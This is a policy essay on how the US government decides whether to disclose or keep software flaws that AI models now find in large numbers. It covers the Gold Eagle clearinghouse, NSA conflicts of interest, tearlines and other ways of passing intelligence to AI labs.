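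A case from December 2026 is close to Hayden's original example of the "nobody but us" argument. The NSA announced on 2 December that AI companies had told the government about discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics behind encryption, and a weakness in a cryptographic system can affect every product that relies on that system.

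Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models in recent months. The two companies had been working separately, according to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not say which algorithms were affected or what an attack would cost, so outsiders can't tell how far their findings overlap.

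Soghoian (2026) asked in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* whether the NSA already knew. The answer isn't public, but either one weakens the argument for secrecy. If the NSA knew, two companies matched it within months of having capable enough models. If it didn't, a well-funded rival with similar models could find weaknesses that the NSA's mathematicians had missed, and the agency is a poor judge of what nobody else can do.

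A government can try to slow rediscovery by restricting the researchers who might find the same flaw. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the labs stop their AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. The restriction might keep American labs from publishing a weakness before users can switch to something safer. It would do little to stop researchers in China, whose models are some months behind the best American ones. Soghoian calls the restriction unwise and expects it to fail.

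### Whether the present process can cope

AI is producing so many flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations, Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026. The NSA, which employs the government's main hackers, had the most to lose from disclosure. Yet Healey and Daniel point out that those hackers themselves wanted to tell makers about some of the flaws they found, because those flaws were so dangerous.

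The numbers support their argument about volume. The board examines disputed flaws case by case, and the process led to only 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. OpenAI's agents produced 948 exploits in little more than a day. If the NSA ran a similar system and submitted the results, experts from ten departments and agencies could not give each flaw the attention the charter expects. They would have to decide in batches, let software sort the cases, or accept whatever the NSA recommended.

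Speed is a harder problem than volume. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, there is a 5.7 percent chance that someone else will find a flaw between the board's yearly reviews. If the rate were 20 percent, the board would need to review each flaw about every three months to keep the risk at that level. If it were 60 percent, someone else would usually find the flaw before a yearly review, and the board would need to review it about every three weeks.

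An abundance of flaws lowers both L and V in the earlier sum, so it is a good reason to spend less time on each decision, but it doesn't favour secrecy over disclosure. L is small because, if foreign hackers can find ten ways through a lab's firewall, closing the CIA's way in leaves them nine, and the board's decision hardly affects the lab's safety. V falls because the CIA can find a replacement for about the price of a used car instead of paying a broker a large sum. L stays small only while the other flaws remain unfixed. Once the firewall's maker has used AI to close the other nine, the CIA's flaw could be the one that lets a thief in.

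Another objection is based on how slowly flaws are patched. Makers and users were struggling to keep up well before the OpenAI run. In March 2026, security leaders said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations were unprepared (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). A technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "vulnerability patch wave", and CISA considered cutting the default deadline for fixing actively exploited flaws on federal systems from three weeks to as little as three days, according to Lawfare. Some old equipment will never be patched, a risk that *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) emphasises.

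Slow patching gives a board some reason to delay disclosure until the maker can deal with the flaw. WannaCry, which succeeded two months after a patch appeared, supports this. But agencies lose less by disclosing if they can keep using old flaws against targets that patch slowly, and delay leaves all labs exposed, including those that would patch promptly. Helping makers and users patch faster is probably a better response. The LessWrong essay predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders, after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027.

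The third objection is the most serious. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that government hackers could have fewer flaws to exploit if software makers use AI to find and fix them continuously. Police and spies who rely on commercial hacking tools would be competing with the makers' AI systems. Each remaining exploit would be worth more, and agencies would fight harder to keep it.

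A flaw's higher value may not justify keeping it secret if the chance of rediscovery has also risen. In the earlier example, V would have to rise from $20 million to $40 million to justify secrecy at a 20 percent rediscovery rate, and to $120 million at 60 percent. But a flaw that has survived a year of intensive AI searching by the software's maker, which no flaw in the RAND data had to do, may be both unusually valuable and unusually hard to find. The case for keeping such a flaw secret could be stronger than it was in 2017.

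The result of that test holds only until the next model is released. OpenAI reported that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so a flaw that every current model misses may be easy for a later one to find. Reviewing the government's stock of flaws whenever a much better model appears would make more sense than reviewing it on a fixed date. The NSA may get some models before the public does, under the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 created. If a lab agreed, the NSA could run the lab's new model on the products in which the government holds flaws and disclose any flaw the model found. To do this safely, the NSA would need its own copy of the model, because a lab that saw which products were being tested could guess that the government held flaws in them.

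## Why AI labs are a hard case for decisions about software flaws

In April 2026 Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, predicted "a real equity conversation" in the government about AI models that find software flaws. She argued that if Americans exploit something in an adversary's network, they must also be able to defend against it in their own critical infrastructure. Her interview appeared in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), published the week Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) is a shorter version of the same report.

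Adamski's reasoning fits AI labs unusually well, because a Chinese lab that the NSA wants to spy on probably runs much of the same equipment as the American labs the agency is supposed to help protect. But Adamski was not talking about AI labs in particular and did not propose that agencies give up any flaws.

### The same equipment on both sides

Labs train AI models on thousands of specialised chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. American labs use Nvidia chips too, so labs in both countries depend on Nvidia's drivers, the programs a computer uses to control the chips.

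Much of the other software is open source. DeepSeek said in 2025 that its training system relied on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that Meta created, and its finished models ran on a version of vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard in 2020. In 2021 it described running 7,500 machines with Kubernetes, a program from Google that distributes work across many computers. Alibaba, which also develops AI models, sells a Kubernetes service to its cloud customers.

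The overlap extends to firmware, the software built into hardware. In 2022 the security company Eclypsium listed manufacturers that used one American firm's firmware for managing servers, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia as well as Huawei and Inspur in China.

Flaws in these shared parts can be serious. In 2024 and 2025 the security company Wiz found flaws in Nvidia's container software, which is supposed to isolate programs on a shared machine. A malicious program could use these flaws to break out of its container and take over the machine. In June 2025 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the server-management firmware on Eclypsium's list. Labs don't publish inventories of their equipment, so outsiders can't tell how many machines on each side have any particular flaw.

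Chinese labs are moving some of their work to domestic chips, under pressure from American export controls and from their own government. Running models on these chips has been easier than training on them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia for training. But in January 2026 another Chinese lab, Zhipu, announced an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

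A lab that switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's also replaces Nvidia's drivers and container software, and may replace the management firmware, since Huawei makes its own controllers. But it can keep Linux, Kubernetes and PyTorch, which all work with Huawei's chips. As Chinese labs switch, a flaw in an Nvidia driver becomes less useful for spying on them but remains just as dangerous to American labs, so the case for disclosing it gets stronger. The switch has little effect on the case for disclosing a flaw in PyTorch, because Chinese labs can keep using it.

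### A hypothetical flaw in server firmware

Suppose the NSA finds a zero-day in server-management firmware that both an American lab and a Chinese lab use. Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Security programs on the server generally can't see what the controller is doing. An intruder who controls it can take over the server and may still have access after the owner wipes the disks.

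If the review board lets the NSA keep the flaw, the agency can watch what the Chinese lab is training and perhaps learn whether it has stolen American weights. But the American lab remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, and a Chinese service that broke in could copy a better model than any the NSA would find at the Chinese lab. However, the NSA could use the same exploit against many other targets, such as foreign ministries and telephone companies, so the Chinese lab may account for only part of the exploit's value.

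Full disclosure would protect everyone who installs the update, including hospitals and banks. It would also fix the flaw in the Chinese lab's servers and end the NSA's access there. Firmware updates are also slow. The firmware company has to write a fix, each server manufacturer has to adapt it, and the lab has to restart machines that may be in the middle of a long training run. Chinese manufacturers that received the fix would presumably have to report the flaw under the 2021 rule, so Chinese hackers might learn of it before the American lab has updated.

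The NSA might prefer to protect only the American labs. CyberSecPolitics (2020), a blog on cyber policy, proposed that the people who supply flaws to the government should help design "covert mitigations", which protect the government's own systems without revealing the flaw. For example, NSA staff could give these labs a filter that blocks one unusual request to the controller. The NSA would keep its access to the Chinese lab, but American hospitals and smaller AI companies would stay exposed.

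The filter is harder to keep secret at a lab than inside the government. Engineers would have to install it on thousands of machines, and a foreign service that had recruited one of those engineers would learn where to find the flaw.

A general rule would reveal much less. The government could require all AI labs to put management controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. This would not look like a response to a new discovery, because NSA and CISA published similar advice in 2023, and CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to take such controllers off the open internet or restrict access to them. The rule would also protect labs against other flaws in the same component, including ones nobody has found yet. Labs would have to pay for the separation, and it would not stop a dishonest administrator. The Chinese lab could also read the rule, and if it followed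 the advice, the NSA might no longer be able to get in.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | The NSA's access | American users stay exposed | Nothing, until someone detects the exploit |
| Disclose it to the maker | Everyone who updates | The NSA's access | The flaw, to anyone who studies the patch |
| Quietly protect American labs | Those labs and the NSA's access | Other American users stay exposed | A strong clue, to everyone who handles the filter |
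| Require labs to isolate controllers | Labs, against many flaws | Engineering work at every lab | Advice that a foreign lab can copy |

A rule that protects labs also makes it easier for the NSA to justify keeping the flaw. In the firewall example, with access worth $20 million a year and possible damage of $200 million, the break-even chance of a hostile service finding the flaw was 10 percent. Suppose the same figures apply here, labs would suffer $150 million of the damage, and isolating the controllers would prevent 80 percent of the labs' share. That would leave $80 million in possible damage and raise the break-even chance to 25 percent.

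If the actual chance is 20 percent, the board should disclose the flaw when the rule is not in place, but keep it secret when the rule is in place. Protecting the labs would therefore hurt the hospitals and banks that would suffer the other $50 million of damage, leaving them with no patch and an expected loss of $10 million a year. The board could avoid this by requiring isolation more widely, or by disclosing the flaw once the labs have had time to prepare.

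### The NSA's several jobs

The NSA would be involved in almost every decision about the firmware flaw. Its hackers would want to use the flaw, while its defensive staff would want American networks to be safe from it. The NSA runs the review board's secretariat, and its director has to write the section 6601 guidance. In July 2026 it joined CISA and bodies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in advising software makers on how to handle reports of flaws, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

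These jobs conflict when the NSA writes for AI labs. If the director's guidance put unusual emphasis on management controllers, a Chinese reader might wonder why and start checking them. If it barely mentioned them, labs would spend their money on other protections. An author who did not know about the flaw could give controllers as much space as their risk seemed to warrant.

In December 2013, a presidential review group recommended separating the NSA's offensive and defensive roles. Obama had appointed its five members after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. The group proposed limiting the NSA to foreign intelligence, making its defensive arm a separate agency within the Defense Department, and having someone other than the NSA's director lead Cyber Command.

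The group mainly argued that hackers who have found a way into a product may resist a patch that would lock them out. It also thought that managers notice a successful break-in more than the daily work of defence, and that outside experts doubted the NSA's commitment to that work. Those experts had some reason for doubt, because three months earlier The New York Times had reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had put a weakness into a method for generating random numbers that NIST had published as a standard. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

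Supporters of the NSA's structure reply that people who break into networks know best how to protect them. The review group accepted much of this and wanted the offensive and defensive staffs to keep working together after a split. The Dutch operation against Cozy Bear supports the point, since the State Department's defenders knew where to look only because spies were inside the hackers' network. But those spies worked for another country's agency, which suggests that spies and defenders can share information without having the same boss.

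The NSA has also sometimes put defence first. In January 2020 it announced that it had found a critical flaw in Windows 10 and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic and disguise malicious programs as genuine ones, according to Loomis and Scott (2021) in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*. They called the announcement unusual, so it is weak evidence of how the agency normally handles such flaws.

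Obama kept one person in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate, still inside the agency. France has kept defence and spying apart. Its cyber defence agency, ANSSI, answers to the prime minister's office and does not collect foreign intelligence.

A separate defensive agency may be less well equipped than an intelligence agency. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Two days later, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, but CISA could learn much less from a briefing than from running the model itself.

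The government could reduce the conflict without splitting the NSA. It could move the review board's secretariat to the White House and have CISA write the guidance for labs with help from NSA specialists. The NSA's hackers and defenders would still work together, but the agency would no longer control the paperwork for decisions in which it has the largest stake. However, CISA's authors would know less about the best-equipped attackers, and the NSA would still decide how much to tell CISA.

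### Labs as suppliers of flaws

Government agencies used to learn of software flaws from their own analysts, brokers and allies. AI labs and their customers now find flaws in much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was extending the project to about 150 more organisations.

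The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's systems for flaws. The article cites a Financial Times report that the NSA had since started exploring the model's use in offensive operations. If so, the NSA was looking for ways to exploit software flaws with the same model that was helping software makers fix them.

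CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* points out that when a private company controls a model that can find software flaws, it is not obvious who should decide whether to disclose them. The lab can report a flaw to the product's maker, tell the government, or do both. Its choice matters because a government that learns of the flaw first could keep it secret.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

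Gold Eagle is the government's main attempt to organise this supply. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury houses it, and the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA support it. Its staff are supposed to collect reports of flaws found with AI, remove duplicates, check that the flaws are real, and help software makers fix the most dangerous ones first. They also "deconflict" scanning, which means stopping several organisations from searching the same software.

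A lab that finds a flaw does not have to report it. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials planned to use closed models such as Mythos in their own search for flaws. SC Media reported that Anthropic was expected to take part.

Published accounts disagree about whether reports of flaws go first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. VINCE is a web platform run by the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes anyone being able to report a flaw through VINCE, even anonymously, and VINCE passing it to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) instead describes Gold Eagle collecting reports and sending selected ones to VINCE.

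The order affects who knows about a flaw before its maker does. The CERT Coordination Center normally tells the maker and publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. If reports reach Gold Eagle first and officials choose which ones to pass on, the 45-day period may not start for the flaws they withhold.

The NSA also has a say in the clearinghouse's design, because the executive order told the Treasury to form it in consultation with several officials, including the Secretary of War acting "through the Director of the National Security Agency". The published material does not make clear whether the agency has access to incoming reports.

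### What experts doubt

Many outside experts expect Gold Eagle to be of modest use at best. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft strategist, doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts and thought reports might wait weeks or months. She also pointed out that researchers outside the programme will keep scanning whatever they like.

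CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that the executive branch should act as a clearinghouse to set priorities and share guidance. Agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they could help software makers decide what to fix first. But they would first have to weigh the risk of exposing a source, as they do when deciding whether to warn a lab.

Collecting unpatched flaws also creates a target. Moussouris asked why a spy would attack more than a thousand software projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The risk depends heavily on how fast the staff work. If 100 serious flaws arrive each week and each stays unpatched for eight weeks, the store holds about 800 at any time, compared with about 100 if makers patch them within a week. At the launch, officials were still building a system to distribute flaws without leaking them.

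The Shadow Brokers case shows that even the NSA can lose such a collection. In fairness to Gold Eagle, the labs have large collections too. But copying all the reports to a central store gives thieves another chance to steal them, and that store would hold reports from many finders.

### Could the government keep a flaw that a lab reported?

No published rule for Gold Eagle bars agencies from using the flaws companies report for hacking. At the end of July, K&L Gates noted that the administration had not explained how it would protect reports or set priorities. The executive order describes the clearinghouse's purpose as finding and fixing flaws. Keeping a flaw for hacking would be hard to reconcile with that purpose, but stating the purpose does not prohibit it.

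The review board's charter fills only part of the gap. If a lab reports a flaw to Gold Eagle and the software's maker doesn't yet know about it, an agency that wants to keep the flaw secret should have to submit it to the board. But the board has no say once the maker knows, and Gold Eagle might tell the NSA about many flaws after that point.

Confidentiality agreements could make matters worse. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), suggested that contract terms might protect companies that take part in Gold Eagle. Companies would mainly want such terms to keep their reports from competitors, regulators and the press. But the charter makes an exception for non-disclosure agreements, so a carelessly worded agreement that stopped officials from telling the maker about a flaw might also keep the board from reviewing it.

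The strongest published limit is probably the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets agencies use what companies share under it only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems and preventing specific threats of death or serious economic harm. Breaking into a foreign lab is not on the list, although an agency could argue that spying on hackers helps protect American systems. The protection depends on how a company submits its report, and K&L Gates warned against assuming that a report sent through a university's platform would qualify. Congress extended the law only until 30 September 2026.

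A lab that finds a software flaw can usually stop the government from keeping it secret by telling the software's maker. The government would need the lab to stay silent, and it has ways of applying pressure. The Record reported that in June the administration made Anthropic take two models offline over security concerns, then relaxed the order weeks later. After that experience, a company might hesitate to refuse a request to delay disclosure, though there is no public evidence that officials have made such a request.

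Officials could also delay a patch without formally deciding to keep the flaw secret. Suppose a lab reports the firmware flaw that the NSA is already using. Gold Eagle's staff could give the report a low priority, or tell other participants that someone was already scanning that firmware. Without published criteria, the lab could not distinguish either action from ordinary administration. A better rule would require staff to report every confirmed flaw to the maker of the affected product by a fixed date, whatever the flaw's priority.

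A flaw that NSA staff find with a lab's model is more clearly the government's own. The charter covers newly discovered flaws however an agency finds them, so the board could let the NSA keep the flaw secret. The board should be more reluctant than usual to allow this, since other users of the model may find the same flaw. The lab might also learn of the discovery if the NSA ran the model on the lab's computers. The lab would then know about an unpatched flaw that might be in its own servers, and the charter has no rule on whether the lab may fix them.

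War Room reports that reformers have long wanted private companies represented on the review board. A seat for AI labs would give the suppliers of many flaws a say in how those flaws are handled. But a lab's representative would see which flaws the government was keeping secret, including some in the lab's own equipment, and would be unable to warn colleagues. A former lab engineer with a security clearance could give the board much of the same expertise without that conflict.

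## How secret intelligence reaches a company in usable form

A lab can report a software flaw to the government in a few minutes, but officials usually have to change intelligence about foreign spies before sending it to a lab. They can remove the secret parts and send the rest, or leave them in and control who sees them.

### Tearlines

Tearlines are rewritten passages that officials release at a lower classification. The name comes from paper reports, where a clerk could tear off the part below a printed line and pass it on. ODNI's directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (September 2012) requires a tearline to give the report's substance "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". ODNI's directive *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) adds that agencies should write tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects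 that information.

Here is an invented example:

| Original report, Top Secret (invented) | Tearline, unclassified (invented) |
|---|---|
| An officer of a foreign service told his superior by phone that they have the password of a storage administrator at Lab A. On the night of 14 March they will log in from a server they rent in Rotterdam. They will copy a model in 2-gigabyte pieces, because the lab's alarm ignores transfers under 3 gigabytes. | Foreign state hackers may use stolen administrator passwords to copy models from US AI companies, and may move the files in small pieces. Source: potentially credible. |

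The original would let the lab reset one password and watch for one server on one night. With only the tearline, the lab has to check every administrator's account for as long as the threat might last. It also has to look for a one-terabyte model leaving in 500 separate transfers, without knowing how small they are.

The most worrying fact in the original is that the spies know how the lab set its alarm. Either someone inside the lab told them or they have already been in the network. The agency could hardly keep that fact in the tearline, because the two officers would recognise their own conversation. With it removed, the officers could infer from the tearline only that someone expects this sort of theft.

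The directive lets agencies leave eight categories of information out of a tearline. These include information that foreign governments shared with restrictions, "sensitive compartmented information" (which has extra access controls and includes many intercepts), and counterintelligence information. A foreign service's plan to recruit a lab's engineer would normally count as counterintelligence information, so an agency could leave it out and still comply fully with the directive.

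The directive pushes agencies to release information about some threats. They must attach a tearline to most threat reports marked ORCON, which otherwise lets the originating agency control where a report goes. If an agency has unevaluated information that identifies a particular American, a target in the United States or a method of attack, the tearline must be unclassified and must state whether the source is "potentially credible" or of "undetermined" credibility. That rating helps a lab decide how much to spend on a response.

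When another agency asks for a tearline, the originating agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. It must justify a refusal, and the other agency can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence. A lab cannot use these procedures, which are for intelligence agencies, and would not know there was a report to ask about, so it depends on an agency such as the FBI to ask on its behalf.

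### Indicators and public advisories

An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as a network address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Officials remove anything that identifies the victim or the source, and often the attacker's name. A company's security software can then load the indicator within minutes. Since 2016 the Department of Homeland Security has distributed indicators through a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA now runs.

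Most indicators soon stop being useful. An attacker can rent a new server for a few dollars, and changing one byte of a file changes its fingerprint. Releasing an indicator also lets the attacker learn that somebody has noticed it. If the agency in the example released the Rotterdam address alone, the spies would abandon the server and perhaps suspect their phones. If it released the address in a list of 500 that mostly came from commercial security firms, they would learn much less.

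Public advisories add an explanation of what the attackers do and how to stop them. They take longer because several agencies have to agree on the text. The attackers can also read them. In August 2026 the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force (2026) published one about China-linked hackers who had built platforms for breaking into networks. It included indicators and details of the hackers' infrastructure. It also revealed that the hackers use the acronyms QTFY, QT and QTCYBER for themselves and their tools, which might well lead them to look for how the agencies found out.

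An agency has less to hide when it learned of a threat by responding to attacks. On 1 December 2026, CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about hackers who use AI agents to automate their intrusions. CISA named five of the tools and said it had responded to numerous such incidents in the United States. It first recommended familiar security measures: putting fewer machines on the open internet, installing updates promptly and giving each account only the permissions it needs. According to CISA, the tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the techniques or the flaws that attackers use. General advice is therefore almost as useful here as specific advice.

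### Briefings for cleared staff, and one-time read-ins

In a classified briefing, officials can describe the target, date and method of an attack and withhold only what would identify the source. Only a few employees hear the briefing, and they usually can't take notes away or repeat what they heard to colleagues who lack clearances. A briefing can happen within a day or so if those employees already have clearances, but the background investigation can take months if they don't. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House said that agencies had given classified briefings on possible Russian cyberattacks to more than 100 companies in a week.

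A one-time read-in avoids the wait by giving someone temporary access to a particular secret, usually after they sign a nondisclosure agreement. In April 2013 the FBI did this for scores of bank executives, after months of attacks that repeatedly knocked banks' websites offline. The executives went to more than 40 FBI field offices and joined a secure video conference on who was behind the attacks. This is probably the most practical route for a lab with no cleared staff, although attending a briefing doesn't entitle anyone to later intelligence.

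The adversary sees only what the company does after a briefing. In the invented case, the lab's head of security could order all administrators to change their passwords that week and call it routine. The new alarm setting would be harder to explain as routine, because an engineer has to change it and may ask why. Each extra person briefed makes a leak more likely, and at a lab the spies have already penetrated, one of those people might be working for them.

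### Signatures that the customer never sees

A signature is a pattern that security software searches for in network traffic or files. In 2011 the Pentagon tested a way of using the NSA's classified signatures to protect defence contractors without showing the contractors the signatures. The NSA supplied them to internet providers, including AT&T and Verizon, whose security-cleared staff used them to scan the contractors' traffic. The providers quarantined infected emails and, when malicious software tried to look up its controllers' servers, redirected it to a harmless address.

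Nothing has to be removed from the signature, because the provider never shares it with the contractor it protects. The contractor gets the protection, and perhaps a notice that the provider blocked something. A signature works as soon as the provider loads it. An attacker can still learn about it by sending slightly different emails to a protected company and seeing which ones get no response.

The Department of Homeland Security took over the project in 2012 and opened it to power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure under the name Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. The programme grew slowly. The department's inspector general counted about 40 participating organisations in May 2014 and criticised the manual reviews that delayed indicators and made their quality uneven.

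This arrangement would cover only part of an AI lab's problem. A provider can't read most encrypted traffic, and it sees nothing when an employee carries a drive out of the building. It also couldn't easily detect distillation, because the thief's questions to the model arrive over the same encrypted connection as everyone else's.

### NSA analysts working with a company

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 so its analysts could work directly with companies, mostly at the unclassified level. Morgan Adamski, who later predicted an "equity conversation" about AI, used to run it. An NSA analyst can suggest that a company look at a certain kind of login on a certain kind of device, without saying why. The company then searches its own records, and it can act on or publish whatever it finds because the evidence is its own.

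This can be the fastest channel, since two analysts who trust each other can exchange leads within hours. It also protects the source well. On the same day in May 2023, Microsoft and the NSA both published accounts of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American infrastructure. Readers in Beijing could not easily tell whether the first clue came from American spying or from what Microsoft could see on its customers' machines.

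But the company can work out from the NSA's questions what the agency is worried about, so a lab that employs engineers from many countries would have to limit who sees them. A hint is also useful only if the company has kept the records needed to investigate it. A lab that deletes its storage logs after 30 days cannot follow up a hint about something that happened months earlier.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

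The main statute on these exchanges, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers sharing in both directions. For sharing by the government, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security to write joint procedures. These must promote the timely sharing of:

- classified indicators, with companies whose representatives have clearances
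- indicators that agencies can declassify
- unclassified indicators
- information about threats to a particular organisation, where appropriate, so that it can prevent or limit the harm
- good security practices

The fourth item is the closest thing in the act to a warning for a particular lab. But it only requires procedures for sharing, which must also protect classified information and sources, and officials decide when sharing is "appropriate". Congress specified that the act creates no duty to share an indicator or to warn anyone after receiving one. So if a lab learned after a theft that an agency had known of the plan, it would have no claim under the act.

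The act's promises to companies are firmer. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) says the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the government or with each other. Officials may not require a company to share indicators in order to receive the government's.

The act was in force in early December 2026, but its latest extension ran only to 11 December, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since repeatedly revived it for short periods in government funding bills. It had lapsed twice by November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress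 to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal without his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

A lapse would not stop agencies from warning labs, because they have other authority to do so, including the National Security Act and Obama's 2013 order on cyber threats. Companies would lose more, since their lawyers would have to reconsider what they can safely pass on. Michael Daniel, a former Obama adviser who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-sharing group, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the first expiry. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were new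 to sharing or about to do more of it. Most AI labs fit that description better than banks do.

### How much the shared intelligence has helped

The 2011 pilot produced the best-known figure on the value of the NSA's secrets to companies. It detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA data that the companies did not already have. Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon, and The Washington Post reported the results in January 2012.

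That is about 4 percent, but the number of cases is small. If the cases were a random sample, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from half a percent to 13 percent. The companies were also unusually well defended, and a company with a weaker security team would probably have gained more. Many had been exchanging threat data with the Pentagon for several years, so some of what they "already had" may have come from the government. The count also does not show how serious the two extra cases were, and either could have been worse than the other 50 together.

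Inspectors general have examined sharing under the 2015 act more often, but mostly to assess the quantity and quality of the information shared. Seven of them jointly review the act every two years and have found that sharing has improved but that classification still hinders it. The Homeland Security inspector general has been more critical of Automated Indicator Sharing. In 2020 the office found that the service had gained participants and volume but that many indicators lacked the context users needed to act on them. A lab that receives only a network address, for example, can't tell whether it belongs to a spy or a spammer. In 2024 the office reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal contributor had stopped participating.

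Neither set of findings covers specific warnings that arrive before a theft, which are what a lab would most want. The Dutch tips during the State Department attack of 2014 are better evidence on those. CISA has also had some success with specific warnings that depend little on spying. In 2023 it sent more than 1,200 notices, often after tips from private researchers, to organisations that ransomware gangs had apparently broken into but not yet locked out of their files. CISA said that some recipients had removed the intruders in time, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have done so anyway.

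A large feed of secret signatures would probably add little for a lab with a strong security team, and least of all for Google, which owns Mandiant, one of the biggest threat intelligence firms. Intelligence agencies have a bigger advantage in learning facts that leave no trace on a company's network until it is too late, such as which engineer a foreign service is about to approach. A tearline is most likely to leave out these same facts.

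### What labs asked for, and what they have

In March 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals to the White House, which was preparing a national plan for AI. Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels between leading labs and the intelligence agencies, modelled on the information-sharing centres that banks and utilities run. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies classified threat intelligence, among other benefits.

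The White House's July 2025 plan called for an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios announced a narrower plan to share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation. NSPM-11 added its optional list of partnership activities in June.

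Labs can receive public advisories, calls from the FBI and, like other companies, CISA's indicators. There is no public information on whether any lab gets regular classified briefings about threats to its weights. Two recommendations that Rosen and Covino made before NSPM-11 suggest that there were gaps in the spring of 2026. They wanted the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and to data centres that hold model weights, for voluntary threat detection. They also wanted ODNI to build dedicated channels for sending threat information to industry "at appropriate classification levels".

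A lab's other business with the government can determine what intelligence it receives. The NSA's collaboration centre offers its free security services to companies that have a Pentagon contract or hold non-public Pentagon information. To get a facility clearance, a company needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, normally because classified work requires the clearance. If the Pentagon ends a lab's contracts over an unrelated dispute, the lab may in time lose its clearance and, with it, the usual way of receiving classified reports, unless an agency head grants a waiver under NSPM-11.

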